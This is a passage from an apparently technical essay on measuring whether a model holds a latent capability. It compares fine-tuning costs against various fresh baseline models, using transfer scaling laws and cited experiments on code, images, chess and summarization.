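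OpenAI's Codex models fall between large savings and ossification, because starting from GPT-3 sped up their convergence but did not improve the final result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports training models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python, for 100 billion tokens. If the ratio of characters to bytes is the same as in the earlier Python dataset, 159 gigabytes is about 110 billion characters. For the largest model, the transfer formula then gives a D_T of about a tenth of D_F, though this extrapolates well past the sizes the formula was fitted on. An extra tenth of data would be hard to notice in the final loss.

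The earlier experiments by Hernandez and colleagues also showed something like this faster convergence. With 10 billion characters of Python, fine-tuning and training from scratch had a similar lowest loss for a given amount of compute. But the fine-tuned models stayed close to that lowest loss for most of their training, while each model trained from scratch was close to it only briefly. A tester who counts compute and sets the target partway through training could find an R above 1 even when both models end up equally good.

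### How far to trust the numbers

Hernandez and colleagues list several limitations. They measured transfer only to Python, using only transformers trained to predict the next token. They also took their training settings from work on natural language and tested other learning rates only a few times.

The training settings are especially worrying for small datasets, where the savings are largest. Training began with a warm-up of 3,000 steps, during which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Each step used 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is about 524,000 tokens, or five times the smallest dataset of 100,000 tokens, so finishing the warm-up would have taken more than 15,000 passes through that dataset. Training ended long before then, and Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that this could confound the results. If the poor settings hurt models with random weights more than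 pre-trained ones, D_T is too high. Setting the fresh model's budget therefore includes deciding how much to tune each run.

They also failed to find a good formula for the loss of the models trained from scratch. Their law therefore gives the distance between the loss curves for fine-tuning and training from scratch, but not the curves themselves. A tester who wants R at a particular loss still has to train some models from scratch.

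Evaluators usually want a target score, such as solving 60% of the problems, and converting a loss into a score adds more uncertainty. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance varies with pre-training loss. Performance closely fit a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. So even if loss follows a smooth law, the amount of training needed to reach a target score may not.

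### Barnett's transfer gap

The Python formula has no term for the amount of pre-training. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a law that has one, borrowing its form from earlier work on images:

L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

L is the held-out loss after fine-tuning, p the amount of pre-training and f the amount of fine-tuning data. A, G, E, α and β are constants fitted for each dataset, and the exponents are unrelated to those in the Python formula. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. As pre-training grows, A · p^−α shrinks towards zero and the law becomes L = G · f^−β + E. G therefore determines how much loss above E only more fine-tuning data can reduce, and Barnett calls it the transfer gap.

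Barnett used 15 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) of Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. He fine-tuned each one on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs. The datasets were biographies from an invented fantasy world, recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, Enron emails, and the genome of a house cat. The amounts ranged from 10 to 1,100 tokens. The largest is only about two pages of text, so these runs probably measure how quickly a model adapts to a kind of document more than how quickly it learns a skill.

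The paper describes p as steps in some places and tokens in others, but it must be in steps. The first checkpoint comes after 5.37 × 10⁸ tokens, or 256 steps at about 2.1 million tokens per step. For the fantasy biographies, A is 284.8 and α is 0.730, so the pre-training term A · p^−α at that checkpoint is about 5.0 if p is in steps and about 0.0001 if p is in tokens. If p were in tokens, pre-training would have no visible effect on the loss at any checkpoint, but Barnett's graphs show the loss falling clearly with pre-training.

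The law can be turned into savings between two checkpoints. Suppose an early checkpoint, after p₁ steps, needs f₁ tokens of fine-tuning data to reach some loss, and a later one, after p₂ steps, needs f₂. Setting the two losses equal removes E and gives

f₁ / f₂ = [(A · p₁^−α + G) / (A · p₂^−α + G)]^(1/β)

This is the factor by which the later checkpoint reduces the data needed. Unlike the factor in the Python formula, it doesn't depend on the target. The table shows it for the last part of pre-training, from 38,000 steps (80 billion tokens) to 143,000 steps (300 billion tokens).

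| Dataset | Transfer gap G | β | E | Data saved by the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy biographies | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.3 times |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 2.1 times |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 3.5 times |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 1.1 times |
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 136 times |

More pre-training keeps helping when the gap is small, as with the mathematics papers, but stops helping when the gap is large, as with the fantasy biographies, because the model has to learn the rest from the fine-tuning data. The other constants explain little of this pattern, since α was similar for all five datasets.

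The cat genome also has a small gap, though Barnett had expected a large one for data so unlike ordinary text. He attributes the small gap to the genome's high E, which suggests that it has little structure for a model to learn. He points out that random digits would probably also show a high degree of transfer, because a model has nothing to learn about them beyond the fact that they are random. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model learned a lot about the target in pre-training or that the target has little structure to learn.

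The figure of 136 for mathematics is highly sensitive to errors in the fit, because the exponent 1/β is about 17. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from 0.038 to 0.070, and changing β alone within that interval gives savings of between about 60 and 2,000 times. Barnett describes his standard errors as relatively tight, which is fair for predicting loss, but the savings are much less certain. Any test that converts small differences in loss into amounts of data will have the same problem when the curves are nearly flat.

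The law also can't be used to estimate how much fine-tuning data a model with no pre-training would need. For such a model, p is zero and A · p^−α is infinite, so the predicted loss is infinite for any amount of fine-tuning data. An appendix replaces p with p + 1, which makes the loss finite but still implausible. For the fantasy biographies, the factor in front of the fine-tuning term becomes A + G, or about 287, whereas a model that guesses uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8 in the same units. Comparing the hypothetical model with no pre-training to the final checkpoint gives savings of a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶.

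Laws with a fitted offset added to p also predicted new data worse, with typical errors of 0.53 or more against 0.13 for the simple law. The appendix's formula for effective data does not help either, because an algebraic mistake makes pre-training reduce the effective data. The underlying difficulty is that Barnett trained no models from scratch. His earliest checkpoint had already been trained on half a billion tokens, so a curve fitted to his checkpoints gives little information about a randomly initialized network.

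### Later laws for supervised tasks

Hernandez and colleagues left open whether their law would hold for supervised learning, in which a model learns to match inputs to labels. In later studies, pre-training usually saves data, but the exponents vary too much to apply the Python coefficients to other tasks.

The nearest thing to a replication is Li, Bonassi and colleagues' *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026). They pre-trained transformers to recognise six heart conditions from electrocardiograms, then fitted the same formula to six other tasks. For all six, fine-tuning needed less data than training from scratch. But for three tasks close to the pre-training task, the exponent on fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 for Python. An exponent above 1 means the multiplier grows with more fine-tuning data. Ten times the data makes it six times larger at an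 exponent of 1.78, but nearly seven times smaller at 0.18.

The exponent on model size was negative throughout, so smaller models had larger relative savings. The relationship between α and closeness is also reversed, since a more distant task, detecting structural heart disease, had a low α of 0.42.

These fits appear only in a short appendix, and Li and colleagues took the data points for them from smoothed curves, so the exact exponents deserve little weight. The reversal could still be real. A language model can predict some Python before any fine-tuning, but a classifier with a new set of labels starts at chance. It may need a fair number of examples before what it has learned about heartbeats improves its predictions, and its savings would then grow with data before they shrink.

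In materials science, the savings seem to shrink with more data, as they did for Python. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) studies models that predict the energy of materials and the forces on their atoms. A model pre-trained on calculations that take less compute but are less accurate, then fine-tuned on 1,000 accurate data points, beat one trained from scratch on more than 10,000, so R was above 10. If the trends continue in straight lines, the advantage disappears at about 720,000 data points for energy and 317,000 for forces.

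R also falls below 1 in language models at a far larger scale than the million-parameter models in which ossification first appeared. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on multilingual models. When training a model for one language, starting from a multilingual checkpoint was better up to between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. With more training than that, starting from scratch was better.

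Longpre and colleagues describe transfer more simply for models that learn several languages together. They multiply the number of tokens in each other language by a fitted weight and add up the results. If a language has a weight of 0.1, ten billion of its tokens count as one billion tokens of the target language. The amount transferred then depends on the data in the other languages and not on the amount of target data. In a savings test, R would therefore equal 1 plus a constant divided by D_F, so a tenfold increase in D_F would reduce R almost tenfold while R is large. The Python law for pretraining on text and other code is close to this, with an eightfold reduction.

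Sometimes the fresh model fails to learn at all. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a pre-trained model reached 69.5% accuracy on a new shape-matching task after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a model trained from scratch was still at 0% after 5,000. The paper concludes that extended training alone cannot make up for the missing pre-training. That goes beyond the evidence, since 5,000 steps is only five times as long. The result shows only that R is greater than 5 for a target of 69.5%. No scaling law can estimate how many steps the fresh model would need from accuracy that stays at zero.

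The savings also depend on the fine-tuning method. According to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), methods that train only a small number of parameters suit small datasets, while updating every parameter works best on large ones. Hernandez and colleagues and Barnett all updated every parameter, so a tester who has a few hundred examples and trains only a small number of parameters might find larger savings than their laws imply.

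### Reinforcement learning

Developers now train many of the abilities that evaluators care about with rewards instead of examples. The usual scaling laws for this kind of training don't measure the effect of pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for instance, fits an S-shaped curve of performance against compute for one fixed model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that larger ones learn more efficiently, with gains that level off at the top of that range. This agrees in direction with a positive β, but all of these models had finished pre-training, so the study has no from-scratch baseline.

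Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, connect the two stages. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on worked lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. Over the range they studied, the share of puzzles solved rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute spent on rewards:

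score = a + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_ref is a fixed reference value, a is the score at that reference, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Models with a lower pre-training loss had a higher a, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99, and models that had seen more pre-training tokens had a higher b. The same pattern appeared in a check on mathematics problems with a one-billion-parameter language model.

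Solving for C gives the savings between a weaker checkpoint 1 and a stronger checkpoint 2 at a target score s:

log₁₀(C₁ / C₂) = (s − a₁) / b₁ − (s − a₂) / b₂

In an invented example, the weaker checkpoint scores 40% at the reference compute and gains 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the stronger one scores 50% and gains 5. The stronger checkpoint then needs 63 times less compute than the weaker one to reach 36% and 100 times less to reach 40%. The savings grow as the target gets harder because the stronger checkpoint also gains more from each tenfold increase in compute, whereas in the Python law they shrink. When testers report R at several targets, the easiest one may therefore not give the largest value.

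The comparison is still between two pre-trained models. Shen and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from random weights is not yet practical for reasoning in language models, because a random model almost never produces an answer that earns a reward and so has almost nothing to learn from. Even weakly pre-trained checkpoints made limited gains in their chess experiments. For such tasks R may be enormous or undefined for any realistic budget, even if pre-training gave the model only the ability to write answers in the right form.

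## Which fresh model should be the comparison?

A network with random weights has to learn the language before it can learn any task involving text. Suppose testers want to know whether a model has a latent ability to answer medical exam questions, and they compare it with a random network. Nearly all of the random network's training will go toward learning English and only a little toward medicine, so R will be huge even if the tested model learned no medicine in pre-training. English is a shared prerequisite, meaning that many tasks require it and any model pre-trained on web text already has it. So almost every task involving text shows large savings against random weights.

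The fresh model doesn't have to start from random weights, though. Testers could use any of these:

- a random twin, which has the same architecture and size as the tested model but random weights
- the cheapest specialist, which is whatever model reaches the target score with the least training, however small it is
- an early checkpoint of the tested model
- a model pre-trained on data unrelated to the task
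- a data-filtered model, pre-trained like the tested one but without the data relevant to the task

### One task, five values of R

The compute figures in this example are invented. The tested model has 7 billion parameters, and its developers pre-trained it on 2 trillion tokens of web text. The testers train each model on medical textbooks and exam questions until it reaches the target score. One unit of compute trains the tested model on a million tokens. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so one unit trains a specialist model with 100 million parameters on 70 million tokens. The tested model reaches the target after 2 units.

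| Fresh model | Cost (units) | R | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random twin | 8,000 | 4,000 | Everything the tested model gained in pre-training |
| Pre-trained on computer code only | 1,200 | 600 | What ordinary text adds to a general readiness to learn |
| Cheapest specialist | 200 | 100 | The advantage over the best available alternative |
| Early checkpoint | 60 | 30 | What the rest of pre-training added |
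| Data-filtered model | 12 | 6 | What the medical text added |

With a threshold of 50, the same tested model's capability counts as latent when compared with any of the top three fresh models, but not with either of the other two.

To see how shared prerequisites cause this, suppose the random twin needs 8,000 units of training: 7,988 for English and general knowledge, 10 for medicine and 2 for the exam format. (Real training requirements don't add up so neatly.) A model that had already learned English and general knowledge but no medicine would need 12 units. Its R would be about 667 against the random twin, so it too would pass easily, but its R against the data-filtered model would be 1.

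The choice of fresh model never changes how tested models rank on a given task. If models A and B face the same fresh model, its cost cancels:

R_A / R_B = C_B / C_A

The model that had learned medicine has six times the R of the one that hadn't, whether the comparison is the random twin (4,000 against 667) or the data-filtered model (6 against 1). So for a single task, changing the fresh model is equivalent to changing the threshold. A tester who used the random twin with a threshold of 1,000 would separate the two models correctly. But choosing that threshold requires knowing how much of the twin's training goes into learning English, and that amount differs from task to task. Using a fresh model that already has the prerequisites removes most of that amount from R, so it is more reasonable to use one threshold for many tasks.

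### Why a twin of the same size can inflate R

The random twin is a simple comparison because it differs from the tested model only in its starting weights. Hernandez and colleagues used it, but when they trained models from scratch on little data, performance stopped improving as the models got larger. A random twin may therefore never reach a target that a smaller network would reach with little training.

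An early study of medical images shows how much the fresh model's size can matter. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. With only 5,000 photographs, ResNet-50, a standard network with 23.6 million parameters, reached 92.2% from random weights and 94.6% after pre-training on everyday pictures. A simpler network with 8.5 million parameters reached 93.6% from random weights. If the target were 93.5%, the smaller network would reach it with those 5,000 photographs, but ResNet-50 trained from random weights would not. Pre-training gave ResNet-50 a 2.4-point advantage over the same network trained from random weights, but only a 1.0-point advantage over the smaller network.

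Raghu and colleagues also found that part of the speed-up came from the scale of the pre-trained weights, not from what the network had learned about pictures. Starting networks from random weights of the same scale was enough to speed up training greatly. Testers who use a random twin could match its weights to that scale, which takes almost no extra work and removes a cause of slow learning unrelated to capability.

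A smaller network isn't always the right comparison. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) compares networks that classify images of cells. EfficientNet-B5 reached 91.4% accuracy with pre-training but only 88.0% from random weights, even with a longer training schedule. The much smaller EfficientNet-B0 reached 90.0% with pre-training. This shows that a small network has enough capacity for the task, but not that it could learn the task from random weights.

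Small networks may also learn less reliably. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites evidence that language models of the same size can either solve a task reliably or fail completely depending on their random starting weights, and that larger models are more likely to succeed. Its own experiments, on models of 14 to 410 million parameters with ten random starts each, confirm that some capabilities appear abruptly and at random points in training. One run is therefore weak evidence of how much compute a fresh model needs. If only one run in five succeeds and each run uses the same compute, getting a working specialist takes, on average, five times the compute of a single run.

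### The case for the cheapest specialist

Someone worried about stolen weights may care most about what the thief could have done without them. The thief's alternative is the cheapest model that does the job, not a random network of the same size, which would be wasteful to train. The specialist is the only comparison in the table that measures the weights' advantage over that alternative.

A small specialist model can perform as well as a much larger general-purpose one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, needed a classifier to mark which tokens in a text are medical. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that are marked. A general-purpose model with 395 million parameters scored 0.794, while a 65-million-parameter model that they pre-trained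 on educational web pages scored 0.808. Larger specialists with a different design reached 0.856. Even these specialists had some general pre-training, so choosing a specialist still means deciding what it may learn from.

However, comparison with a specialist has two serious defects as a test of latent capability. Nobody can be sure which specialist needs the least training, so the measured R is only an upper limit and may fall when someone designs a better one. A specialist may also use a shortcut that is unrelated to how hard the task is for a language model. For example, a pocket calculator adds without any training, so R for addition against a calculator is zero for any language model that needs fine-tuning, even one that can already add perfectly and only has to learn how to write the answer. A low R against a specialist therefore means that the weights give little advantage, but it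 doesn't show whether they contain the capability.

### Fresh models that share the prerequisites

**Early checkpoints** are the most convenient way to give the fresh model some English. Developers often save them anyway, and they share the tested model's architecture, initial random weights and data, so the comparison isolates the effect of later training. But an early checkpoint may already have part of the capability, which would hide some of the savings. Later training also improves general skills, which can exaggerate the savings.

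The result also depends heavily on the checkpoint, so a tester who is free to choose it can get almost any R. Under the law that Barnett fitted for the statistics textbook, the final checkpoint, at 143,000 steps, needs about 1,900 times less fine-tuning data than the checkpoint at 1,000 steps, 9 times less than the one at 10,000 steps, and 2 times less than the one at 38,000 steps. The largest figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates well beyond the 10 to 1,100 tokens that Barnett used for fine-tuning, and changing the exponent β within its 95% confidence interval moves the figure between about 600 and 60,000.

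Savings between checkpoints also don't show whether the model trained on the target material. Pythia's pre-training data included the Enron emails, but the mathematics papers appeared after its creators had collected that data. Yet under Barnett's fitted laws, the last part of pre-training saved far more fine-tuning data on the mathematics papers than on the emails.

Giving the fresh model **unrelated pre-training** helps account for savings that come from a general learning benefit, which makes a model quicker at many tasks. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) tested Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, on classifying small pictures supplied one pixel at a time. It scored 67.4% after pre-training on text and 52.6% from random weights. Ordinary text has little to do with rows of pixels, so most of the 15-point gain is unlikely to be knowledge of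 the task. Compared with a copy that starts from random weights, the pre-trained model would still show savings that suggest a latent ability to recognise pictures. Comparing it with a model that also has unrelated pre-training should remove much of this effect.

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) draws a related distinction between a head start on a task and learning to learn, which means acquiring expectations that make new tasks easier. It says that ordinary pre-training gives a model a head start. The picture result suggests that pre-training can also help in more general ways. A fresh model with unrelated pre-training is meant to have this general help without the head start.

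It is hard to decide what counts as unrelated data. Computer code contains English comments, arithmetic and logical structure, which could all help with medical questions. But data that has less in common with the task teaches the fresh model fewer of the prerequisites. Music contains no English, for example, so a model pre-trained on it would still have to learn to read, and the problem of shared prerequisites would return.

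**Data-filtered models** come closest to isolating what the savings test is supposed to measure. If two models have the same architecture and pre-training, except that one never saw medical text, a difference in how much fine-tuning they need is probably due to what the other learned from that text. Their English, reasoning and ability to learn new tasks should be nearly the same.

This depends on a filter that removes the right data. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from their training text while keeping biology, so they had to decide where one ends and the other begins. In a savings test, that decision determines what counts as the capability and what counts as a prerequisite. R rises if the filter also removes biology, because the fresh model must then learn that too, and falls if the filter leaves in some medicine, because the fresh model starts with part of the capability.

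Filtering out all the relevant text is hard. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from short French passages in its English training documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, and at their largest scale this set back the learning of medicine far more than removing whole documents did. But their classifier detects medical knowledge, and they point out that text containing no medical knowledge can still help a model with medicine. So a filtered model may have learned more of the capability than its creators intended.

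The other objection to a data-filtered model is that making one requires repeating the pre-training, which few organisations could afford for a frontier model. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they stopped at 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in. Testers could train a smaller model on filtered data, but then the fresh model would differ from the tested one in size as well as data.

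### What may the fresh model train on?

Testers must also decide what the fresh model may train on. The strictest rule allows only labelled examples of the task. For the tweets, this means the model may learn only by predicting whether each one is positive or negative. A looser rule lets it use the same tweets in other ways, such as learning to fill in missing words before it sees any labels. Researchers call this self-pretraining, and it requires no outside data.

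Amos and colleagues found that it makes a large difference. One of their tasks was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative from its individual characters:

| Model | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, random weights | 69.3% |
| Another transformer, random weights | 79.1% |
| Pythia-70M, pre-trained on general text | 83.4% |
| The other transformer, self-pretrained on the reviews | 91.0% |

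The pre-trained Pythia reaches a target of 83%, but both models trained only on labels miss it. If testers allowed only labels, the savings would therefore look unlimited. With self-pretraining, a fresh model beats the target by 8 points, using no text beyond the reviews. Longer training on the labels probably would not have brought the other two fresh models to the target, because Amos and colleagues trained them until their performance stopped improving. They also report significant gains from self-pretraining when both methods get the same compute. The pre-trained Pythia was at a disadvantage because it had learned to read text in pieces larger than single characters.

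Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) found similar results with ordinary language models in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*. They compared self-pretraining with standard pre-training on books and Wikipedia for ten classification datasets. Self-pretraining used between 10 and 500 times less data, yet it gave better results on seven datasets with one type of model and on five with another. A savings test that forbids self-pretraining is therefore likely to count savings from better use of the task's own data as savings from pre-training. It seems fairer to allow self-pretraining and count its compute.

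### A ceiling on R

The most generous rule lets the fresh model use any data, including the tested model's original pre-training data. This puts a ceiling on R when testers count compute. Let C_pre be the compute used to pre-train the tested model, and C_ft the compute needed to fine-tune it to the target s.

1. A random twin can repeat the original pre-training at a cost of C_pre.
2. It then has the same weights as the tested model, so it can reach s by the same fine-tuning at a further cost of C_ft.
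3. C(θ_fresh, s) is the least compute that reaches s, so it is at most C_pre + C_ft.
4. Dividing by C_ft gives

R ≤ 1 + C_pre / C_ft

An exact repeat requires the same random starting weights and the same data order. Which capabilities appear depends a lot on chance, so a twin with different starting weights might turn out worse. In that case the ceiling holds only approximately.

In the earlier Code Llama comparison, Llama 2 had already trained on 2 trillion tokens and needed about 260 billion more to reach the loss that an identical model reached from scratch in 500 billion, so R is about 1.9. The ceiling is 1 + 2,000/260, or about 8.7. Under this rule, R could not have exceeded a threshold of 10, however badly the fresh model did on code alone.

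More generally, for R to exceed a threshold k, C_ft has to be less than C_pre / (k − 1). A large R therefore requires C_ft to be small relative to C_pre. This isn't sufficient, because the fresh model may be able to reach the target with much less training than repeating the pre-training would take. In the earlier example of adding 199 invented symbols, the ceiling on R is about 17 million, but R is 1 because a random network learns the task just as quickly as the pre-trained one.

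Testers can also use the yardstick that Harding and Sharadin suggested, the original training compute, to calculate the ceiling on R. They divide it by the fine-tuning compute and add 1. If the result is low, they can rule out a large R without training a fresh model.

The same reasoning applies to an early checkpoint, which needs only the rest of the original run. Its ceiling is 1 plus the ratio of the remaining pre-training compute to C_ft, so a checkpoint from halfway through has about half the ceiling of a random twin.

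However, the derivation depends on the unit. If testers count only labelled examples of the task, the fresh model can repeat the pre-training and become a copy of the tested model without adding to the count, so R can never exceed 1. Testers who count examples must therefore forbid training the fresh model on the original pre-training data, and R then has no upper limit.

### Is any comparison the right one?

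Few studies run several of these comparisons on one task. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton came close in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* (2021). They fine-tuned small versions of T5, a transformer from Google, to write summaries. They also trained a pointer-generator, an older design that can copy words from its input. The table gives the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

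| Model before training on the task | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| T5, random weights | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Pointer-generator, random weights | 29.7 | 19.6 |
| T5, pre-trained on nonsense words | 35.2–35.8 | 13.2–15.7 |
| T5, pre-trained on Wikipedia | 32.0–34.1 | 19.2–20.9 |
| The official pre-trained T5 | 39.4 | 24.7 |

These are scores after a fixed amount of training data, so they don't give R directly, but they show which fresh models would reach a given target with that much data. For news, the random T5 doesn't reach a target of 29 even when trained on all 10,000 articles, so the number it needs could be anything above 10,000. The pointer-generator reaches the target, so it needs at most 10,000. The ranking also changes with the task. Pre-training on nonsense gives a stronger fresh model than the pointer-generator for news but a weaker one for film reviews, so testers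 can't assume that the most demanding comparison for one task will be the most demanding for another.

A critic could call the test arbitrary, arguing that if a capability is latent against one fresh model and not against another, latency isn't a property of the tested model at all. The usual reply is that each comparison answers a different question. The random twin shows whether pre-training helped, an early checkpoint shows when it helped, and a specialist shows whether the weights are worth stealing. This reply seems right, but it concedes that a claim of latency is incomplete until the testers name the fresh model.

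In the invented medical example, the random twin's R of 4,000 is the product of two ratios. The random twin needs 667 times as much training as the data-filtered model, which needs 6 times as much as the tested model. Only the factor of 6 is evidence about medicine, so reporting both factors would tell a reader much more than reporting 4,000 alone.

The data-filtered model is the strongest candidate for testing whether the model already had this particular capability, because it is the only one designed to have the prerequisites but lack the capability. The case for using it is weakest for skills that no filter can isolate. A classifier can learn to recognise medical vocabulary, but planning and deception appear in texts as varied as novels, court reports and football commentary. A corpus with every trace of them removed might no longer teach a model ordinary English.

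## What budget should the fresh model get, and how large must the savings be?

Testers must decide how large R has to be before a capability counts as latent. This threshold, k, largely determines when they can give up on the fresh model. If the fresh model has used k times the resources needed to fine-tune the tested model (k × C_ft) without reaching the target, R must be above k, so the testers can stop. For example, if fine-tuning took 20 hours on one chip and k is 100, the fresh model gets 2,000 hours.

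This makes the test practical in many cases, because a latent capability should need little fine-tuning. But 2,000 hours is the right budget only if chip hours are the right measure and the testers trained both models about as well as anyone could.

### Examples, steps, compute and money

Testers can count the labelled examples a model needs, its gradient steps (updates to the weights, each calculated from a batch of examples), its compute, or the total cost. In a made-up example, the tested model trains on 500 expert demonstrations 3 times each, and the fresh model, which has a tenth as many parameters, trains on 5,000 demonstrations 60 times each. Each step uses 10 demonstrations, and each demonstration costs $20 to write. Training the tested model on one demonstration once takes one unit of compute, which costs a cent.

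| Currency | Tested model | Fresh model | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Gradient steps | 150 | 30,000 | 200 |
| Compute (units) | 1,500 | 30,000 | 20 |
| Money | $10,015 | $100,300 | 10 |

With a threshold of 15, the capability is latent in steps and compute but not in examples or money. Steps are the least informative of the four, because a tester who gives the fresh model batches of 100 cuts its steps to 3,000 without making the training any cheaper. Money is useful for judging what an attacker could afford, but R in money moves with wages and chip prices even when neither model changes. (Bits are a further option, in the form of codelength, which needs no target score.)

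Savings in examples can differ from savings in steps because a network can train on the same examples many times. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compares networks trained to find objects in photographs from COCO, a standard collection. Some started from random weights and others from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled pictures. They were scored by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right objects in the right places. Trained on the same 10,000 photographs, the pre-trained network reached 26.0 AP after 60,000 steps and the random one reached 25.9 after 220,000. At 16 photographs per step, that is about 96 passes through the photographs against 352. So R is about 1 for data, counted in photographs, and about 3.7 for compute, counted in steps.

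More passes over the same data eventually stop helping. With only 1,000 photographs, the pre-trained network reached 9.9 AP and the randomly initialized one reached 3.5, although both did equally well on the training photographs. The randomly initialized network had overfitted, so it needed more photographs, not more passes. Such a network peaked at 9.3 AP with 3,500 photographs and reached 25.9 with 10,000. For a target of 9.9 AP, R in photographs is therefore between 3.5 and 10, but R in steps has no finite value if the fresh network may use only the original 1,000 photographs.

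"The amount of data" needs a definition. "Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" also compares total training, including the ImageNet pre-training that the savings test leaves out. By its count, the pre-trained network had processed about 15 times as many images as one trained from scratch for three times as long on COCO. The two had processed nearly equal numbers of pixels, because COCO photographs are much larger. It is safest to report examples and compute separately, along with the number of passes, so that readers can see whether a large R in one came from using less of the other.

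### Every measured cost is an upper bound

A run that reaches the target shows that its cost was enough, but not that a smaller one would have failed. Suppose the fresh run used a times the least it could have, and the fine-tuning run b times the least it could have, with a and b both at least 1. Then

measured R = (a / b) × true R

Training the fresh model poorly inflates R, and fine-tuning poorly deflates it. If a is 5 and b is 1, a true R of 3 would be measured as 15.

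The COCO experiments show how easily the fresh run can fall short. On the full set of about 118,000 photographs, He and colleagues varied the number of steps for a network called ResNet-50:

| Steps | AP from random weights | AP after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

The shortest schedule, a typical one for fine-tuning, left the fresh network 3.5 points short, but the gap disappeared with three times as many steps. A tester who stopped at the shortest schedule might have concluded that the fresh network could not learn the task.

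People used to believe that such networks were hard to train from scratch partly because of one component, batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over the pictures in a batch. Object detection uses large pictures, so only a few fit in memory at once and the averages are unreliable. A pre-trained network can reuse the averages from its pre-training, but a random network has none. He and colleagues replaced the component in both networks with versions that don't have this problem. Before that change, a tester would have measured savings that came from the reused averages and had nothing to do with recognising objects.

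A fresh network may also need different settings from a pre-trained one. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), networks with random weights generally did best with a higher learning rate and more weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, than fine-tuned networks. Longer training always helped them, but it did not always help fine-tuned networks. He and colleagues gave their fresh networks the settings that suited the pre-trained ones. When they searched for the fresh network's best settings in the 1,000-photograph experiment, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4 AP, still well short of the pre-trained network's 9.9.

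The learning rate also affects when testers can fairly stop a run. In the COCO runs, AP jumped each time the learning rate dropped near the end of training. A fresh run cut off before the drop will look worse than one planned to end at that point. Testers should therefore measure C_ft first, then plan the fresh run to finish at k × C_ft.

The layout of the data can make fine-tuning less effective. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, to choose good chess moves. They presented the game so far either as a single block of standard notation or as a conversation with one move per message. Models fine-tuned on the single block behaved similarly regardless of the wording of the instructions. Those fine-tuned on separate messages made more illegal moves. More fine-tuning might have closed the gap, but a tester who chose the conversation layout would have measured a higher C_ft for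 the same starting weights, and so a lower R.

Sometimes the weights themselves cause the difficulty. Springer and colleagues found that long pre-training harmed OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning, even when they tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was the best of three before fine-tuning, but afterward it did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint and only about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token one. A savings test with a demanding target could therefore give the most capable base model the lowest R. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may be confined to smaller models or begin later in larger ones.

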